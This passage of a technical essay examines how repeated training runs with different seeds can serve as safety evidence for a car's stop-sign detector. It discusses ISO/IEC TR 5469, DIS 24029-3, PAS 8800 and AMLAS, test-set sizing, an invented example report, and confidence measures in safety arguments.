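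TR 5469 is weaker on redundancy. The committee describes training several models independently so that they are unlikely to make errors on the same test cases. But models that differ only in their seeds often make the same errors, as McCoy and colleagues found. The committee's advice on diversity is better, because it recommends different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. The committee also warns that comparing two AI systems built from the same data source is unlikely to reveal whether the tests cover every hazardous situation.

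In the same passage, the committee asks how far AI systems "with the same training conditions differ in their performance and robustness". A multi-seed study measures this directly, but the committee raises the question as a way to choose members for an ensemble, not as evidence about a single deployed model.

### Test size and the assumption of a fixed program

TR 5469 gives clearer advice on test-sampling error. It recommends deriving the size of a test set from the target failure rate and the confidence level. For a detector that recognises people, for example, it expects this to require a large test database. It accepts that testing gives no hard upper limit on the error rate, only a confidence interval that holds if the test data resemble the data in use.

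The committee also suggests testing rare but dangerous events more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. This gives better evidence about those events, but the raw score no longer estimates performance on the road. Suppose a detector finds 98% of signs in clear weather and 88% in rain, and rain makes up a tenth of driving. It would find 97% of signs on the road overall. If half the test frames show rain, it scores 93% and seems to fail the 95% requirement. The team has to compute a rate for each condition and weight the rates by how common each condition is on the road.

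An annex to Part 7 of IEC 61508 covers statistical testing of software that already exists. It uses the calculation for zero failures, treating each demand on the software, such as one approach to a sign, as a trial. The demands must resemble those in real use, and the team must be able to detect every failure. The calculation also assumes one fixed program, so it can apply to a frozen network but not to a training procedure.

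If each of the carmaker's twenty detectors completed 1,000 separate approaches without missing a sign, the combined 20,000 approaches would support an average miss rate of at most 0.015% across the twenty detectors. For the shipped detector alone, its own 1,000 approaches would support a miss rate of at most 0.3%.

The committee says that extending the statistics used for random hardware failures and "proven in use" software to AI is relatively new. To show why performance needs statistical treatment, it uses the example of cross-validation, in which a network's score changes with the data in each training fold. Each fold produces a different network, so the spread of the scores describes the training procedure and not the deployed network.

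### Documents in preparation

ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is the planned successor to TR 5469 and will add requirements. It began as a single document, but in May 2024 ISO/IEC registered the requirements as a separate first part. According to BSI's notice of the proposed project, a second part will give guidance, and the series will apply to all types of AI and include details on machine learning. The German standards body DIN still listed the first part as a project in May 2026, and the British catalogue still listed TR 5469 as current that August.

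ISO and IEC are also writing a statistical part of their series on the robustness of neural networks, which is the ability to keep performing well under difficult conditions. They released the draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (DIS 24029-3), for comment in December 2025, so its wording may still change. It defines stability as unchanged output when the input changes in specified ways. This is a property of one trained model, whereas EASA asks about the stability of the learning algorithm.

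The ISO/IEC draft includes repeated training among its ways of preparing data. In one example, a team resamples its training set with the bootstrap, retrains on each new set, and reports the standard deviation or a confidence interval of the scores. In another, the team compares scores across cross-validation folds. The draft doesn't mention seeds, so a team that follows it would usually report variation from the data and from the seed as one figure.

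The draft overstates what the bootstrap measures by presenting it as a test of how robust a model is to changes in the data distribution. Every resampled set comes from the same original data, so the bootstrap shows how much the result depends on which examples the team happened to collect. It can't show how the model would perform in snow if the original footage contains none.

The draft's rules for passing a test are also loose. The team has to set a threshold beforehand, so it can't adjust it to fit the result. But a system passes the targeted tests if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, however few tests were run. With a threshold of 1%, a detector that passes all of 20 tests would count as robust, although the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 14%. Applying the threshold to the upper bound would fix this, and the detector would then need 299 tests without a failure.

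### PAS 8800 and TR 5469 compared

| | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of document | Specification with requirements | Technical report without requirements |
| Field | AI in road vehicles | AI and functional safety in any industry |
| Main basis | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | IEC 61508 |
| How a team classifies its AI | By the safety requirements it must meet | By six usage levels and three technology classes |
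| What supports the safety claim | An assurance argument written for the project | Acceptance criteria for data, training and outputs, within an overall argument |
| Size of the test set | Not derived in Hawkins's example, which has no intervals | Derived from the target failure rate and the confidence level |
| Chance in training | Many candidate models in Hawkins's example, with no report of their spread | Recognised as a source of safety violations, with no number of runs |
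| Where a study of repeated runs could fit | Assurance claim points, if the argument relies on other runs | Process analysis of offline training |

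## What a multi-seed report can support in a safety case

The twenty training runs become safety evidence only when the carmaker ties them to particular claims. The standards leave the project to make that argument. Researchers at the University of York have developed a method for organising it, Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Their worked example is nearly the same as Hawkins's road-sign detector and has the same 95% requirement.

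### Where several runs fit in AMLAS

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the assurance of a machine-learned component into six stages. The team first decides which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet, and in which environment. It then translates those safety requirements into ones that engineers can measure on a model. The third stage covers the data, and the fourth covers training and choosing a model. In the fifth, people who took no part in development verify the chosen model, and in the sixth the team installs it in the vehicle. Each stage has an argument pattern, which is a diagram of claims with blanks for project details.

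Results from several runs fit best in the fourth stage. Its pattern includes a claim that the development process was suitable for meeting the safety requirements, with a development log as evidence. Paterson and colleagues note that chance in training makes every candidate model different, but they don't count the candidates that failed. A team could add that count to the log with little effort.

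The sixth stage applies to the first release and every later update. It also covers changes made to the network for installation. The car's computer may need a lighter software library that stores each weight with fewer digits, so the installed network is not quite the one the team trained. Paterson and colleagues therefore have the team repeat the verification tests on the car's own hardware. For aircraft, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends evidence of performance from the model during development, the finished model, and the version that runs on board. A model claim should therefore rest on tests of the converted network.

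### A report for the stop-sign detector

The carmaker's report might look like this. The entries are invented, and the bounds are at 95% confidence.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training procedure | Architecture, settings, footage and software versions, all frozen before the first run |
| Varied between runs | Initial weights, data order and augmentation, with a new seed for each run; processor arithmetic left uncontrolled |
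| Held fixed | Training footage, settings, type of graphics processor |
| Runs made | 22 started and 20 scored. A power cut stopped two, and the team restarted them with the same seeds. An annex lists six earlier runs with other settings |
| Bars | 95% of all frames and 90% of frames in heavy rain, set by the vehicle safety team before the first run. The rain bar is lower because the car drives more slowly in heavy rain and films each sign more often |
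| Tolerance | At most 10% of runs may miss a bar; accepted by the head of vehicle safety |
| Failures | 2 of 20. One run missed both bars and another missed only the rain bar |
| Upper bound on the run failure probability | 28% |
| Verdict | Not established. The team will test every new model before release |
| Choice of the deployed run | By lot from the 18 runs that met both bars, before the fresh tests |
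| Fresh tests of the deployed run, as installed in the car | 3,872 of 4,000 frames from 400 new signs (96.8%, lower bound 95.8%). In heavy rain, 570 of 600 frames from 60 of those signs (95.0%, lower bound 91.2%). No sign missed in every frame |
| Not covered | New training footage, new settings, snow |

The lower bounds assume a correlation of 0.3 between frames of the same sign. The report also needs the results for each condition on the original test frames.

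| Condition | Frames | Signs | Mean of 20 runs | Standard deviation | Worst run | Deployed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 3,600 | 90 | 97.0% | 1.0 points | 93.0% | 97.3% |
| Heavy rain | 400 | 10 | 92.0% | 4.9 points | 73.0% | 94.0% |
| All | 4,000 | 100 | 96.5% | 1.3 points | 91.0% | 97.0% |

One run passed on its overall score of 97.0% but fails the rain threshold, with only 88% in heavy rain. Counting it as a failure raises the upper bound from 22% to 28%. The rain scores come from only ten signs, so differences between runs may reflect those signs more than rain in general.

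An assessor needs the full list of runs because publishers often mention only the one they kept. In the survey by Choi and colleagues, two model cards disclosed that the released model was the best of three seeds, and one mentioned a run with a different learning rate that collapsed and was discarded. Each card gave results only for the chosen run.

Under Choi and colleagues' approach, a team that wants a better verdict starts a new report that includes the earlier one. Earning a favourable verdict can take many runs. At 90% confidence and a 10% failure tolerance, a procedure that truly fails 5% of the time has a 43% chance of a favourable verdict from 59 runs, and needs 128 runs for an 80% chance.

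Choi and colleagues also foresee two misuses. Readers may mistake a favourable verdict for a safety certificate, although it covers only one bar on one test set. A publisher may disclose a failure rate and then treat every customer as having accepted the risk. Naming the person who accepted the tolerance makes the second misuse harder, but it doesn't show that the people on the road had any say in that decision.

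### Six claims

| Claim | Does the report support it? |
|---|---|
| The deployed model meets its requirement on data like the test set | Yes, through the fresh tests of that model |
| The training procedure is dependable | Only up to the bound, which here is too high |
| The next retrained model will pass | Weakly |
| The requirements cover the behaviours that matter | No, though differences between runs can expose a gap |
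| The failure rate is extremely low | No |
| The model is safe in conditions the data lack | No |

**The deployed model meets its requirement.** The lower bounds from the fresh tests, 95.8% overall and 91.2% in heavy rain, both exceed the required values. The other nineteen runs add little evidence for this claim. They could add more if the fresh tests were small, but only under the assumptions that any argument from other runs requires.

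The fifth stage of AMLAS also allows formal verification, such as a mathematical proof that no small change to a given image can alter the model's answer. The share of test images for which such a proof succeeds is called certified robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that its standard deviation across models that differ only in their seeds is larger than the improvements published in recent papers. A seed that outperforms others on one set of images may not do so on another. The team therefore has to repeat the proof for every new model.

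**The training procedure is dependable.** This claim needs a stated tolerance for failed runs. The carmaker tolerated a failure rate of 10% but can show only that the rate is at most 28%, so its report doesn't support the claim. The runs would support the weaker claim that fewer than a third of runs miss a set threshold. Repeated training can still establish dependability better than any other claim, because each run tests the procedure directly and a larger study would show whether the failure rate is within the tolerance.

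If 18 of 20 runs passed, and all failure rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next retrained model will pass is (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 86%. This estimate holds only if the procedure doesn't change, but most teams retrain because they have new footage. The report is more useful for planning. As Choi and colleagues point out, a procedure that fails with probability β needs on average 1/(1 − β) runs to produce one model that passes. Twelve monthly releases would therefore take about 13 runs at the observed failure rate of 10%, and about 17 at the upper bound of 28%. The team can promise to ship only models that pass their tests, since this depends on its release rules and requires no forecast.

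A multi-seed report can't show that the requirements cover the behaviours that matter, because every run is scored against the same requirements. Paterson and colleagues allow a detector to report a nonexistent stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, a detector that just meets this limit could report a false sign about every three seconds. That is acceptable only if later software ignores isolated detections, and testing twenty models that all met the limit would not reveal the problem.

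Under AMLAS, engineers check the requirements separately, either by expert review or by simulating a vehicle whose component obeys them. Neither check needs a trained network. Some gaps in the requirements appear only in use. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer diagnosis tool, already in clinical use, whose users encountered a hazard that the designers had not listed. The tool correctly flagged a cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

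Repeated runs can still hint at a gap in a requirement. The stop-sign requirement calls for detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres but does not specify which ones. If some passing models miss mostly the first frames of an approach and others miss scattered frames, the team has found a behaviour that affects braking and that the requirement does not address.

A multi-seed report does not by itself show that the deployed model's failure rate is extremely low. The probability that a training run fails is easy to confuse with the rate at which a model misses frames. Even if 299 runs without a failure showed that at most 1% of runs fall below the 95% bar, each passing model could still miss up to 5% of frames. Testing can cover only a limited number of approaches by the deployed model, and approaches by other models don't count towards its total.

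However, several runs can undermine such a claim without any labelled frames. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. If two runs disagree on one approach in 1,000, at least one of them errs on one approach in 2,000 or more, so a claim of one error in 10,000 can't be true of both.

A multi-seed report cannot show that a model is safe in conditions missing from the data. Agogino and colleagues list three ways in which unfamiliar inputs reach a model: the description of the operating conditions may be incomplete, the team may have sampled the described conditions badly, or the surrounding system may fail to filter out inputs that the model was never meant to receive. These problems call for a better description, more data and a better filter, none of which comes from repeating training on the same data.

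### Would the money be better spent on testing?

A project manager could reasonably object to paying for the runs. The same money could pay for filming more signs, and tests of the deployed model bear directly on the most important claim.

Suppose a carmaker has €40,000 to spare, enough for either 20 training runs at €2,000 each or 800 newly filmed and labelled signs at €50 each. The team already tests each model on 400 signs and releases it only if it never misses a sign completely. Suppose also that one run in ten has a hidden fault that makes the model miss one sign in 200, while good models miss none. A faulty model passes the test on 400 signs with probability 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or 13%. Adding the 800 new signs reduces that to 0.2%. Finally, suppose the extra runs would help the team find the cause and halve the share of faulty runs. This is plausible, since Choi and colleagues cut one procedure's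 failures from 21% to 2%, but not guaranteed.

The table gives the chance that at least one faulty model reaches the road within a year.

| Situation | No extra spending | 800 more test signs | 20 more training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen model | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Monthly retraining, same test signs every month | 16% | 0.3% | 8% |
| Monthly retraining, new test signs every month | 16% | 12% | 8% |

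The manager is right about a frozen product. If the model finds all 1,200 signs, the upper bound on its rate of complete misses also falls from 0.75% to 0.25%, while additional training runs would not change that bound.

With monthly retraining, improving the training procedure is better than adding test signs only if the team has to film new signs for every release. The 800 signs are then split into about 67 a month, which barely improves each test, while a better training procedure benefits all twelve releases. If the team can reuse the same signs every month, adding test signs is better by a wide margin.

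A test set can last that long only if it stays independent of development, as Paterson and colleagues require of verification data. The team can then reuse its signs for some time, until the camera or the signs change. If it moves old test footage into the next training set, or adjusts its settings after studying the failures, it has to film again.

If a training run takes minutes, as with the small language models that Choi and colleagues fine-tuned, the team doesn't have to choose between runs and tests.

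### Putting a number on confidence

Some engineers attach a degree of confidence to each claim in a safety case. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this for a detector of construction cones, using the belief, disbelief and uncertainty of Subjective Logic. In tests the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so its recall, the share of cones found, was 95.66%. Dividing each count by 2,442, the number of cones plus two, gives

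belief = 2,334/2,442 = 0.9558, disbelief = 106/2,442 = 0.0434, uncertainty = 2/2,442 = 0.0008.

Herd and Heinemann attach these numbers to a claim about the model's performance, and then add some uncertainty because the dataset may have flaws.

The belief of 0.9558 is an estimate of how often the detector finds a cone, not the chance that the claim is true. If the tests were independent and nothing else were known, the chance that the detector's true recall exceeds 95% would be about 93%. The chance would be 18% for a required recall of 96% and practically 100% for 90%. Because the belief is 0.9558 in all three cases, a safety case should state the required recall and calculate the confidence for that threshold.

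The uncertainty of 0.0008 reflects only the size of the test. Cones stand in rows, so one parked lorry can hide several at once. If the results were as correlated as the carmaker's frames, with a design effect of 12.7, the 2,440 cones would be equivalent to about 192 independent ones and the uncertainty would be 0.010.

Herd and Heinemann also update the numbers while the detector is in use. A monitor examines ten frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Violations lower the belief at once, while frames without violations raise it gradually. They tested this in a simulator, where the true positions of the cones are known. A car on a real road would need another way to detect missed cones.

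All of this evidence concerns one frozen detector, so the numbers don't need to account for chance in training. Leaving it out becomes a gap when the model changes. Herd and Heinemann suggest that a lasting drop in confidence could trigger retraining, but the retrained detector would be a new draw from the training process, and both the 2,440 test results and the road record would come from the old one.

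The gap is largest if someone uses the same numbers to support a process claim, such as "this training procedure yields detectors with adequate recall". The evidence for that claim is one trial, the run that succeeded. With one success and no failures, the formulas give a belief of 1/3, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 2/3, about 800 times the uncertainty of the model claim. The carmaker's eighteen successes in twenty runs give a belief of 0.82, a disbelief of 0.09 and an uncertainty of 0.09.

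A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, could include evidence about both the training procedure and the trained model while keeping the two separate. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) builds one for the obstacle detector of a self-parking car. It combines the suitability of the data, the robustness of the model and the adequacy of the tests with conditions such as fog and lighting, which the car's sensors measure as it drives. The carmaker could add the failure rate of its training procedure as one influence on the model's quality, and the results of fresh tests as effects of that quality. After retraining with an unchanged procedure, it would keep the failure rate, delete the old test results and test the new model.
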